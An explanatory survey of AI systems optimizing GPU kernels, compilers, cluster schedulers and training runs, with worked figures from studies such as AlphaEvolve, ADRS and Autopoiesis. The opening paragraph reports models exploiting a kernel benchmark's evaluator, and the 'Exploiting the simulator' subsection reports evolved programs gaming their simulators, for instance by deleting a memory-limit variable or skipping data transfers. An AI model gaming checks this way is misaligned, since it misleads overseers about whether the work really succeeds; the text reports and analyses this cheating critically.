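Here too, models often cheated. During the benchmark's development, 29% to 50% of submissions from leading models exploited the evaluator. Most often, the submitted pass called PyTorch's existing matrix multiplication instead of combining operations itself. A check of the source code caught 78% of the violations, and monitoring the operations at run time caught another 18%.

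### Editing the compiler's output

An AI system can also improve the code a compiler produces without changing the compiler. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the intermediate representation (IR) of a FlashAttention kernel, which engineers rarely edit because a compiler has already optimized it heavily. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of up to 32.5%. Such a large gain on already optimized code suggests that the compiler's general rules fit this kernel poorly.

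Because AlphaEvolve changed only one program, the researchers could check it like any other kernel, with random tests and a final review by experts. But the next compilation from source would overwrite the edit. Engineers can study the edited code to find out what was slow, then add the improvement to the source, but they have to do this for every kernel.

### Generating GPU assembly directly

*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, September 2026) describes experiments that bypass Triton's compiler. GPT-6 Astra reads a Triton kernel and writes PTX for a particular GPU, with the input sizes and number of threads already fixed. It then refines the code in the usual loop of tests, timings and profiles, with several subagents trying out each planned change. The test inputs are chosen to provoke overflow and rounding errors.

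The baseline was Triton's own output after automatic tuning on the same GPU. For common kernels on an L40S, an H100 and a B200, the results included:

| Kernel | Speedup over tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| Activation functions, such as ReLU | about 1x |
| Matrix times vector | 0.98x to 1.15x |
| Softmax | 1.08x to 1.29x |
| Convolution | 1.17x to 2.23x |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 0.83x on the H100, about 1x on the others |
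| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 1.61x on the H100, 1.15x on the L40S, about 1x on the B200 |

The largest speedup, 3.34x, was for BitDelta, which stores each weight as a single bit meaning +1 or −1. Triton's code unpacks each bit b, computes 2b − 1 as an integer, converts the result to a 16-bit floating-point number and puts it in shared memory. In that format, +1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit. GPT-6 Astra's code therefore moves the stored bits directly into the sign positions, producing two weights with one instruction, and writes them straight to the memory that feeds the matrix units. Triton's compiler has no rule for this shortcut.

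Some of the headline numbers are best cases. The paper's summary gives a 1.37x speedup for FlashAttention on a B200, which was the best of five separate runs that averaged 1.24x and went as low as 1.08x. The baseline was a Triton version of FlashAttention, not FlashAttention-4 or cuDNN.

Costa and colleagues tested whether the model was translating or recalling familiar kernels by giving it randomly generated programs of about 150 lines that implement no known algorithm. It translated all of them correctly. It also followed the code when they tried to mislead it, for example by naming a kernel ReLU and requesting a different function in the comments. These results are good evidence that the model works from the code it is given, but we can infer little from them about how often its translations fail in general.

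This ability is recent. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73x Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97x and GPT-6 Astra 1.00x. It is also expensive compared with an ordinary compiler. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while the search cost up to $1.50 for most simple kernels and roughly $5 to $12 for convolutions and matrix multiplications. A company can easily justify $12 for a kernel that runs all day on thousands of GPUs, but not for every kernel a researcher tries once.

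### Testing a translation and proving it

Nobody can show that GPT-6 Astra will translate every valid program correctly, so a system like this does not meet the requirement for compilers given at the start of this section. Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each translation separately. Confidence in a translation then depends on how good the check is.

A proof of equivalence covers every input, unlike a test. To get one, Costa and colleagues used Volta, an existing verifier for PTX. Volta runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. If a kernel adds inputs a and b and doubles the sum, Volta records the output as 2(a + b). A translation that computes 2a + 2b passes because the two formulas are algebraically equal. Volta follows every thread in a block this way and checks for threads that could overwrite each other's data or wait for each other forever.

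The original Volta did not support the newest GPU instructions. When the researchers accepted only kernels that it could verify, the model had to avoid those instructions, and some kernels became much slower. These are the results on a B200 in 16-bit format:

| Kernel | Proved and tested | Only tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| Convolution | 0.77x | 1.35x |
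| FlashAttention | 0.78x | 1.37x |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24x | 1.03x |

The team then extended Volta to cover more instructions. The new version could verify the unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent papers. BitDelta, which has the largest speedup in the paper, is not among the six and was checked only by tests, presumably because Volta cannot reason about code that manipulates the individual bits of a floating-point number. Volta also cannot handle kernels whose execution path depends on the data, or atomic operations, in which several threads update the same location.

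Even a successful proof depends on the verifier being correct. The extension increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and Costa and colleagues do not claim that their additions are sound, so the extended Volta might accept an incorrect kernel. The proof also covers only the PTX code, not the machine code that NVIDIA's assembler produces from it.

Volta treats floating-point numbers as exact, so it misses differences caused by rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits could compute 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two ways. If it rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting, the result is 0. If it uses a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0001. Volta would treat the two versions as equivalent, so a kernel also has to pass the numerical tests.

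### A C compiler written by agents

Agents can also write a conventional compiler, which then runs without any model. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch at Anthropic. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler, written in 100,000 lines of Rust, could build a working version of the operating system Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

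The agents had no internet access and no manager. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and started again. This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was effectively a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

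Carlini solved this with GCC, the long-established open-source compiler. A script compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the randomly selected files, and the script could narrow it down further. Each agent could then work on bugs in different files. The experiment therefore depended on two things that a team writing a compiler for a new accelerator would not have: a trusted compiler for the same language and test suites that people had built over many years.

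The finished compiler also calls GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on an x86 machine. Linux limits this code to 32 KB, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, and Opus 4.6 could not get it below the limit. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

With all its optimizations on, the new compiler produced slower code than GCC with all of its optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other limitations, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features, even after he added automatic tests to block such changes. This suggests the compiler would be hard to maintain, since compilers in use constantly need new features. These limits may not have lasted long, though, because the previous model, Opus 4.5, could not write a compiler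 that handled any large project, and Opus 4.6 has since had several successors.

### Whether agents still need a compiler

The case for generating code directly is strongest for new hardware. New chips often add features that a compiler's intermediate representations may not be able to express, so developers have to extend every stage of the compiler or write assembly by hand. Costa and colleagues argue that a model could support a new chip for much less than it costs to build and maintain an optimizing compiler. They tested only NVIDIA GPUs, whose instructions are well documented, so the approach remains untested on new hardware with less documentation.

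In *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, Klaiber (2026) objects that compilers already solve many of these problems with very little computation. An algorithm can plan a chip's memory in milliseconds, while a language model performs billions of operations for each token of its answer. An agent that needs to convert a video runs a video program instead of computing the pixels itself, and Klaiber expects agents to use compilers in the same way. He also expects models to write parts of compilers. His objection is strong against using a model for every compilation, but weaker against using one for a few expensive kernels, where an optimization the compiler misses can save a lot of money.

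In November 2026, the developers of TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, argued for keeping a small, stable compiler, but for a new reason (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*). Without one, agents would have to reinvent the same representations and tools for each kernel, using up tokens and time. A shared intermediate representation (IR) also makes it easier to build checkers for errors in memory access and synchronization, and the team has defined its IR in the proof language Lean so that verification takes little effort. The developers can imagine a future compiler that no longer compiles anything, but write that "we will still need compiler infrastructure to understand and verify programs."

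Apache TVM's new language, TIRx, leaves out automatic, heuristic optimizations and gives kernel writers close control of the hardware. The project's *Overview* presents it as a base for kernels written by AI agents as well as experts. Apache TVM (2026) acknowledges that hiding hardware details, as Triton does, works well for established kernels on mature hardware.

#### CAKE: a compiler designed for agents

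*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests NVIDIA's system of the same name, in which agents write kernels in an intermediate representation that names each buffer, assigns work to groups of threads and states which group waits for which. The compiler works out details such as memory addresses. It also checks the program before it runs on a GPU and reports which buffer or group has a problem, whereas an agent that writes CUDA directly may only see the program crash or hang.

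Agents also propose changes to the compiler. When a kind of failure recurs, they add a check for it, and when an expert kernel uses a technique that the compiler's intermediate representation (IR) can't express, they propose an addition to the IR. Each change has to pass tests on a collection of existing kernels, and people decide whether to merge it.

For the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a kernel for k-means clustering without seeing any existing low-level version. Three runs used CAKE's IR and three used CUDA and PTX directly, each limited to 80 million tokens. The median speedup over a tuned Triton kernel was 1.144x with CAKE (range 1.041x to 1.205x) and 0.928x without it (range 0.852x to 1.151x). The result supports CAKE's design but can't settle the dispute, because the ranges overlap and the test covered one kernel at one size. A stronger model might also need less help, since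 GPT-6 Astra already writes competitive PTX without it.

The practical results are more persuasive. An agent using CAKE wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, a recent alternative to ordinary attention, that was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official version and worked in the SGLang serving engine. Ye and colleagues have submitted four kernel changes to FlashInfer. One of these, a mixture-of-experts kernel, was 6.2 times as fast as FlashInfer's when they timed the whole call but only 1.2 times as fast in GPU time, because most of the gain came from removing gaps between separate kernels.

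A library has to accept any input size. After tuning kernels for particular sizes, Ye and colleagues' agents therefore grouped the sizes and added code that picks a kernel for each group, with a general kernel as a fallback. For three machine-learning routines, the resulting collections were 1.42 to 2.12 times as fast as the existing versions across 434 sizes, with no wrong answers. CAKE supports only NVIDIA GPUs so far, and its performance estimates work only for the H100 and B200.

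#### Evidence against an intermediate representation

Together, a company that offers AI models in the cloud, reached a different conclusion with its own agent-based compiler. According to Barber, its developers hoped an IR would help agents understand a serving engine, since the agents spent about 20% of their time reading the engine's source files. But agents with full access to the source code eventually produced faster results, because even an extended version of TorchInductor's IR could not express some of the optimizations. Access to a knowledge base lowered the speedup by 25% to 31% for the same optimization time, and expert-written strategies did worse than a prompt that only asked for the fastest possible code.

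The two findings may be compatible. CAKE's agents wrote one kernel at a time in an IR that is extended when something is missing, while Together's agents worked on a whole serving engine with an IR designed for an ordinary compiler. Together also kept the compiler components that narrow the search, including a cost model that rules out unpromising ways of dividing a model among GPUs before any agent works on them. Barber, who works on this kind of software at Meta, concludes that compilers are splitting into separate tools rather than disappearing.

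OpenAI is changing an existing compiler to suit this way of working. Its engineers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to remove heuristics from Triton's compiler, because these can make a small edit to a kernel trigger different passes and change its speed unpredictably. For example, they removed the pass that automatically combined a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add, which could alter a kernel's rounding. OpenAI then added the instruction explicitly to its own kernels that had relied on the pass. Other Triton users had to find and fix their own affected kernels. Some began searching their code at the conference where OpenAI described the change, when they heard it was already in the public version.

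## Scheduling jobs and balancing load across a cluster

A cluster scheduler decides which machine runs each job, and poor choices leave expensive hardware idle. AI systems improve schedulers with the same loop of writing, testing and revising that they use for kernels. An evaluator can time a kernel on its target chip, but nobody can test thousands of scheduling rules on a working data center. Most searches for better rules therefore score candidates in a simulator.

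### Packing jobs onto machines

A job needs several resources at once, such as processor cores and memory. The jobs on a machine can't use more of any resource than the machine has:

sum of the jobs' needs for r ≤ the machine's capacity for r, for every resource r

Scheduling jobs across a cluster is a version of the bin-packing problem, which is hard to solve well even with a complete list of jobs. A scheduler also has to place each job as it arrives, without knowing which jobs will come next.

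Bad packing strands resources. Suppose a machine has 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, and its jobs use 12 cores and all of the memory. The other 20 cores stay idle because any new job would need some memory. A better mix of jobs would have used up both resources at about the same rate.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers

Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, finds the machines with enough room for a job and then ranks them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the heuristic that scores each machine. The search started from the heuristic Google was using at the time. It tested candidates in a simulator that drew on snapshots of past workloads and capacity from across Google's data centers. The resulting rule is only a few lines long:

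score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The two ratios add up to at least 2, and they reach this minimum when c and m are equal. Machines therefore score well if their free cores and free memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, two machines might compare like this:

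| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free cores | 8 | 16 |
| Free memory | 32 GB | 20 GB |
| c | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| m | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| c + m | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| m/c + c/m | 2.00 | 3.51 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Left over once the job starts | 4 cores, 16 GB | 12 cores, 4 GB |

Machine A scores higher, and a second job of the same kind would still fit on it. On machine B, the job would leave 12 cores but only 4 GB of memory free, so most of those cores would probably stay idle.

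The terms c and m also lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill. An emptier machine with 40 free cores and 160 GB would score −2.2 and beat machine A. The common "best fit" rule instead prefers the machine that the job would come closest to filling. Novikov and colleagues describe their rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not suit other companies. It also has no term for accelerators, so its success offers little evidence about scheduling scarce GPUs or TPUs.

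Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which Google could have used to train a neural network to rank the machines. They preferred it because its code performed better and because engineers can read the code, debug it and predict what it will do. Anyone can check one of the code's results by hand, as in the table above.

The new rule beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then introduced it in all its data centers. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the data centers, or say how much capacity was stranded before. A gain measured in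 working data centers is still much stronger evidence than a simulated one.

### Balancing experts across GPUs

Load balancing inside a model is a similar problem. A serving engine spreads the small networks of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, over many GPUs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that some experts are more popular than others, so a few GPUs are overloaded while others wait. A load balancer copies the popular experts and rearranges all of them to even out the work. It aims to maximize

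balance = average tokens per GPU / tokens on the busiest GPU

If three GPUs handle 100 tokens each and a fourth handles 300, the average is 150 and the balance is 0.5. An even split would give a balance of 1.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve to write a faster load balancer. It was one of 11 problems on which the group tried this method, which it calls AI-driven research for systems (ADRS). The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), adds newer models and two more search systems, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. The first study reports a speedup of 5x and the second 13x. Both figures refer to the running time of the balancing algorithm, not to the model's inference:

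| Balancing algorithm | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source version | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Unpublished version from a leading AI lab | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Evolved version | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

All these versions spread the work about equally well, with a balance of 0.66, so the GPUs do not produce tokens any faster once the experts are in place. The benefit depends on how often the engine rebalances. At once a minute, the 13x speedup saves at most 18 milliseconds per minute, or 0.03%. DeepSeek's version would take more than 1% of each minute, but the AI lab's engineers had already eliminated nearly all of that time.

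The evolved code is faster because it replaces slow Python loops with PyTorch operations on whole arrays and assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag. Suppose eight experts, with loads from 8 down to 1, are assigned in that order to four GPUs, one per GPU in each round. If both rounds start with the first GPU, the total loads are 12, 10, 8 and 6. If the second round runs in reverse, each GPU has a total of 9. The evolved code can calculate every position in the zigzag at once with simple arithmetic, whereas DeepSeek's version looks for the least loaded GPU each time it places an expert.

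The AI lab's version also uses a zigzag. Its code is not public, so Cheng and colleagues think it is highly unlikely that the Gemini models were trained on it. *ContextEvolve* (2026) reports that two search systems each found the zigzag within ten rounds. Search can evidently find this trick easily, but the trick is not new, since sports leagues use the same order when teams take turns picking players.

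Searches in both *ContextEvolve* and the December study also found an old method for allotting seats in a legislature and used it to decide how many copies each expert gets. If there are ten places and the exact shares are 4.6, 3.3 and 2.1, the experts first get 4, 3 and 2 copies. The last place goes to the expert with the largest remainder, so the final counts are 5, 3 and 2. The search in the December study was stuck until the researchers added a hint about proportional allocation.

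The 13x result was also better than what ShinkaEvolve, which produced it, typically achieved. Over three runs with each model, its average score for balance and speed combined was 0.118 with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini 3, both below the human-written baseline's 0.127. Each search took about five hours and cost less than $15, so a company that wants only one good balancer can run several searches and keep the best result.

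### Meeting deadlines on spot instances

Cloud providers sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price. They can take a machine back at any time, and the job then loses time setting up on another. A customer with a deadline has to choose between using a spot instance, paying full price and waiting.

The best published rule for choosing between spot and full-price instances is Uniform Progress, from 2024. It spreads a job's work evenly over the time available, so a job with 10 hours of work and a 20-hour deadline should have done 5 hours after 10 hours. If the job is behind schedule, it runs on a spot instance when one is available and on a full-price instance otherwise. But the rule uses even spot instances that will disappear within minutes, and the repeated setup can use up most of the time gained.

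The evolved policies track how stable the supply of spot instances has been. When the supply is unstable and the deadline is far off, they wait. As the deadline approaches, they switch to a full-price machine and stay there until spot instances have been steadily available for a while.

The reported savings range from 6% to 50%, depending on which part of the two studies one reads. The detailed case studies give these figures:

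| Setting | Baseline | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region, average | Uniform Progress | 7% | 6% |
| One region, best single workload | Uniform Progress | 16.7% | 35% |
| One region, average | simple greedy rule | 23.8% | 20% |
| Several regions, average | extended Uniform Progress | 26% | 17% |

The results are consistent only for one region. With several regions, a policy must also choose where to run the job. No published rule existed for this, so the researchers extended Uniform Progress to try the regions in turn. The October study's case study and results table give a saving of 26% over this baseline, but its abstract gives up to 50%, its introduction 49% and another summary 48%, without explaining the difference. The December study's introduction gives roughly 35% for several regions, but its case study gives 17%, and its averages over three runs imply only 12% to 14%.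 The 35% was probably confused with the figure for the best workload in one region.

The evolved policies save about 6% or 7% in a single region and roughly 12% to 26% across several regions, where the baseline is weaker. The 6% saving depended on the search system. With GEPA and Gemini 3, the average cost fell from 101.7 to 95.7 in the study's units. OpenEvolve's policies averaged 107.4 with Gemini 3 and 112.7 with GPT-5, both worse than Uniform Progress.

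The single-region searches took about five hours and cost up to $20 in October and $30 in December. At a saving of 6%, a company would earn back $30 after spending $500 on such jobs. These costs exclude the work of writing prompts and building evaluators, which typically took a few hours to a few days, but include many wasted attempts. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify failures in 420 logs. About a third of the failures came from programs that did not run or exceeded their limits, and roughly half came from searches that stopped making progress.

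### Serving policies from Glia and Autopoiesis

A serving cluster has to route each request to a machine, decide when to process it, and add or remove machines as demand changes. A common measure of success is goodput, which Shen and colleagues define as

goodput = number of requests that meet both time limits / length of the period

One limit applies to the wait for the first token and the other to the average time for each later token. If 1,000 requests arrive in 100 seconds and 800 of them meet both limits, the goodput is 8 requests per second. A cluster can therefore process more requests and still have a lower goodput if too many answers are late.

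Glia, a system from 2025, writes policies for routing, scheduling and scaling. It works more like a research group than an evolutionary search. One agent forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment in a simulator and analyzes the measurements, while another supervises. For example, an agent might suspect that long answers are filling up the KV cache and forcing the engine to evict other requests. It could then simulate the same traffic with the long answers spread over more machines, and write a new routing rule if the delays disappear. Engineers can judge whether an explanation like this applies to their own cluster, which they couldn't do from a score alone. Shen and colleagues list tests of Glia both in a simulator and on GPUs.

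#### Rewriting the policy while the cluster runs

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, present a system that keeps rewriting its policy during operation. The policy consists of two functions. One decides whether it is time to make a new plan, and the other makes the plan, which covers how the cluster divides requests, GPUs and parts of the model. The cluster keeps serving users throughout, so replanning has a cost even when the new plan is better. Jiang and colleagues minimize the time needed to complete a recorded workload:

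total time = time to make and run the first plan + Σ (t_old + t_switch + t_new)

The sum runs over every later plan. While the scheduler works out a new plan, the cluster spends t_old on the outdated one. It then spends t_switch moving data and model weights, and t_new running the new plan at full efficiency. An example from Jiang and colleagues compares a policy with two variants, leaving out the first plan:

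| Policy | New plans | t_old | t_switch | t_new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 7.6 s | 12.0 s | 25.2 s | 44.8 s |
| Variant A | 5 | 5.5 s | 4.0 s | 24.0 s | 33.5 s |
| Variant B | 1 | 10.0 s | 17.0 s | 23.0 s | 50.0 s |

Variant B has the most efficient plan once it is in place, but takes the longest overall because making the plan and switching to it are slow. Variant A makes smaller changes more often. The language model receives this breakdown for each candidate as well as the total, so it can identify which part of the total time a change affected.

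The live system regularly sends a record of its recent traffic and available machines to a separate process, which runs an evolutionary search for better policies. The search tests new policies by replaying the record in a simulator. If one beats the current policy, the live system loads the new code at its next check without interrupting requests. Each search starts from the previous search's best policies, since conditions usually change gradually.

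In one of the team's experiments, a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during bursts, and a policy tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady periods. This supports changing policies as traffic changes, though an engineer could also write a few in advance and switch between them.

Jiang and colleagues report that Autopoiesis improved performance over existing serving systems by 34% on average and by up to 53%. The baselines were DistServe, HexGen and SpotServe, which researchers had designed for clusters of identical GPUs, clusters of mixed GPUs and spot instances respectively. The tests used three real clusters:

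- 32 H100 GPUs
- 64 GPUs of four different types
- up to 64 A100 GPUs, with the number changing during the test

The gain over these baselines combines the effects of Autopoiesis writing its own policy and continuing to update it. A test on real clusters is more convincing than one in a simulator, but these clusters are tiny compared with a large provider's. Jiang and colleagues also describe no step in which a person reads the new code before it takes effect. The Berkeley researchers could read and understand every evolved program in their case studies, which they count as a reason to trust the method.

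### From the simulator to the data center

Any simulator's estimates are wrong for some policies, and a search tends to select policies whose estimates are too high. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The policy that looks best will appear about 2.5% better than average. With a standard deviation of 3%, it will appear about 7.5% better, which is more than the average saving on spot instances in one region. Real errors are not independent, since similar policies share them, but a small simulated gain is believable only if the simulator is very accurate.

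The evidence for the systems in this section varies:

| System | What it controls | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | choice of machine for each job | simulator, then Google's data centers |
| ADRS studies | placement of experts, use of spot instances | simulators |
| Glia | routing, scheduling and scaling | simulator and GPUs |
| Autopoiesis | the serving plan and when to change it | simulator and GPU clusters |

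The expert balancer's speedups are partly an exception because the researchers timed a real program, although no experts moved between GPUs.

#### Unrepresentative workloads and overfitting

The simulator for expert balancing is 168 lines long, and its loads come from two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of school mathematics problems. A company whose customers mostly write code would probably see heavy load on different experts. The zigzag should still work there, because it depends only on the order of the loads, but a more finely tuned rule might not. Google avoided much of this mismatch with Borg by using records from its own data centers and testing on newer records. Autopoiesis also replays its own cluster's traffic, but a recent record won't include a holiday peak or a kind of failure that last happened months ago.

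A search can overfit even to representative workloads. Cheng and colleagues varied how much detail the evaluator gave about spot-instance policies. Policies found with feedback on overall cost alone cut costs by 7.7%. Adding detail on the five worst scenarios increased the savings to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every workload yielded only 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues think the full breakdown encouraged overfitting.

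Their other evidence is less clear. They write that testing on too few patterns of availability made policies worse on new workloads. But their appendix describes similarly shaped savings curves for searches that used 3% and 100% of the training data, with the three policies in the same order. The search for a single region used 30% of the workloads for feedback, and the final results cover the full set, which may include that 30%.

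#### Exploiting the simulator

Several ADRS searches found flaws in their simulators. One program for balancing experts achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, until the researchers required at least one copy of each. Another, meant to place several models on shared GPUs, deleted the variable holding the GPUs' memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued as if memory were unlimited. A third, which planned data transfers between clouds, cut costs 90% by not sending some of the data.

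A real cluster would expose these three tricks almost immediately, because models would run out of memory or data would be missing. A subtler flaw, such as a simulator that slightly underestimates the time to restart a job, could go unnoticed much longer. Cheng and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the model could rewrite a whole file, and they recommend starting with small edits to a limited part of the code. AlphaEvolve's work on Borg was even more restricted, since the new rule could only reorder machines that Borg had already approved.

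#### Rare failures

An average hides rare but serious failures. The spot-instance studies therefore rejected any policy that missed a deadline, and in the multi-region case they tested policies on 106 records of spot availability. Even if these records were independent, a policy that met every deadline in 106 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 3% (at 95% confidence). For a company that runs 10,000 jobs a month, a 3% failure rate would mean 300 missed deadlines a month. The real uncertainty is larger, because the search appears to have used the same records to choose the policy.

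Cheng and colleagues suggest testing in stages, first with a simple cost model, then with increasingly detailed simulators, and finally on the real system. The last stage would normally begin on a small part of a cluster, so that operators can undo the change if something goes wrong.

### Use in production

Shen and colleagues surveyed 14 systems in which language models plan or schedule work on clusters, and found production deployment reported only for AlphaEvolve. They do not claim to cover every paper, and companies may use such systems without publishing about them. Some of the others have run on real machines. CacheCraft, for example, evolves rules for clearing the KV cache and tests them on GPUs. SchedMate, which adds language models to existing schedulers for deep-learning jobs, has run on a live cluster. It reads a job's source code and logs to estimate how long the job will take,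 and cancels poor placements.

Google has since extended AlphaEvolve to other rules of this kind. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had improved the way Spanner, Google's distributed database, reorganizes stored data. This cut write amplification, the amount of data written to storage for each unit of data in the original request, by 20%. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing what to remove from a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Novikov and colleagues do not name the systems that use the new cache rules.

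## What faster components save in training and serving

A company that trains or serves a model pays for the whole job, and any one kernel is only part of it. Most of the speedups in the previous sections are for single kernels, and researchers seldom report how much these speedups shorten the whole job. Google has published both the kernel speedup and the overall time saved for one kernel used to train Gemini. Together, these figures give a rough limit on how much more time could be saved by making that kernel faster.

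### One kernel in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster. Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, a kernel that takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast saves

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means that s is 1.23, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7%, and p is 1% divided by 18.7%, or 5.3%. If it means that the running time fell by 23%, p is 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took roughly 5% of the training time. Rounding in the 1% figure matters more than the wording, since a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 2% and 8%.

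With a share of 5.3%, further speedups of the same kernel would save this much compared with the original training time:

| Kernel speedup | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23x | 1.0% |
| 2x | 2.7% |
| 10x | 4.8% |
| infinitely fast | 5.3% |

AlphaEvolve has already achieved almost a fifth of the saving that would come from eliminating this kernel's running time entirely. A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a large job. A run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours, so a 1% reduction would save 216,000 chip-hours, or about $430,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

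The calculation assumes that everything else waits while the kernel runs, which is often untrue on a large cluster, where chips exchange data while they calculate. If a training step has 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 70 milliseconds of communication running at the same time, it takes 80 milliseconds. Doubling the speed of all the arithmetic would cut the step only to 70 milliseconds, because the communication would still take that long. The 5% is therefore the share of time during which training waits for this kernel, and the kernel may run for longer than that.

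### Splitting the job across chips

A change to how the work is divided among chips can affect the whole training step. Training a large model needs several times as much memory as its weights take up, so the job does not fit on a single accelerator. Engineers combine three ways of splitting the job:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to process. The groups then have to combine their updates.
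- Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrices into pieces, so chips exchange partial results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different chips, which pass the data along like an assembly line.

With 512 chips, there are 55 ways to combine the three if each number is a power of 2. The best choice depends on the model, the chips and the network. In a simple pipeline, chips at the end of the line wait for the first data to arrive, and chips at the start run out of work early. If the pipeline has k stages and the batch is cut into m pieces, then

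idle share = (k − 1) / (m + k − 1)

With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 32 pieces, they are idle 18% of the time, and the step runs 1.54 times as fast with no kernel changes. In practice the gain is smaller, because each piece contains a quarter as many tokens and the kernels may no longer do enough arithmetic per byte to keep the chip busy.

According to Shen and colleagues, using language models to propose these plans is a recent development. One advantage of an agent is that it can use a profile to decide which number to change, because the profile shows whether chips are waiting for partial results or for the next piece of the batch. A conventional program could try all 55 plans, but each trial takes up the whole cluster. At five minutes per trial on 512 chips, trying every plan would use about 2,350 chip-hours, while an agent that found a good plan in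 five trials would use about 210.

An agent can easily beat a poor default plan, so the fairest comparison would be with a plan by experienced engineers or a conventional search given the same number of chip-hours. Shen and colleagues find that reported gains from orchestrating workloads depend on the baseline, the workload and whether the test used a simulator or a real cluster. Language-model researchers have largely not explored other sources of lost training time, including saving checkpoints, dealing with slow machines and loading data.

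### The NanoGPT speedrun

Few outsiders can measure the speed of a full-scale training run, but the NanoGPT speedrun is a small public version of one. Contestants train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The smaller of its two tracks started from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and the clock stops when the model predicts a set of web text well enough.

METR analyzed the history of this track in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31x. Each record built on the one before, so an average gain of about 4.6% per record was enough to reach 31x.

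METR, with help from Claude Code, classified each record by the depth and origin of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. Record 12 gained 30% just by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing variants of attention. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, the training algorithm Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 have since used Muon for much larger models.

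By April 2026, the official history credited AI agents with a part in four records:

| Record | Agent system | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | distributed training and the links that let data bypass layers |
| 60 | Locus | a fused kernel for calculating the model's error |
| 69 | Aster | how a kernel reads and writes memory |
| 72 | Station | a higher minimum learning rate and a phase of training on short sequences |

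Teams had built all four systems specifically for machine-learning research and optimization. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep or as a breakthrough, but it does not consider this strong evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people. That caution is reasonable, because if a third of later records contain an invention, four picked at random would have about a 20% chance of containing none.

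Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug people had missed for months. No timing or test had exposed the bug, so finding it may be the agents' most interesting contribution for anyone who maintains such code.

Each of the four records also credits a person, and METR does not know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agents used. Models may have learned relevant ideas from public code and papers. These records are therefore evidence that agents can contribute to a well-optimized training program, but not of how much cheaper or faster they are than the human contestants.

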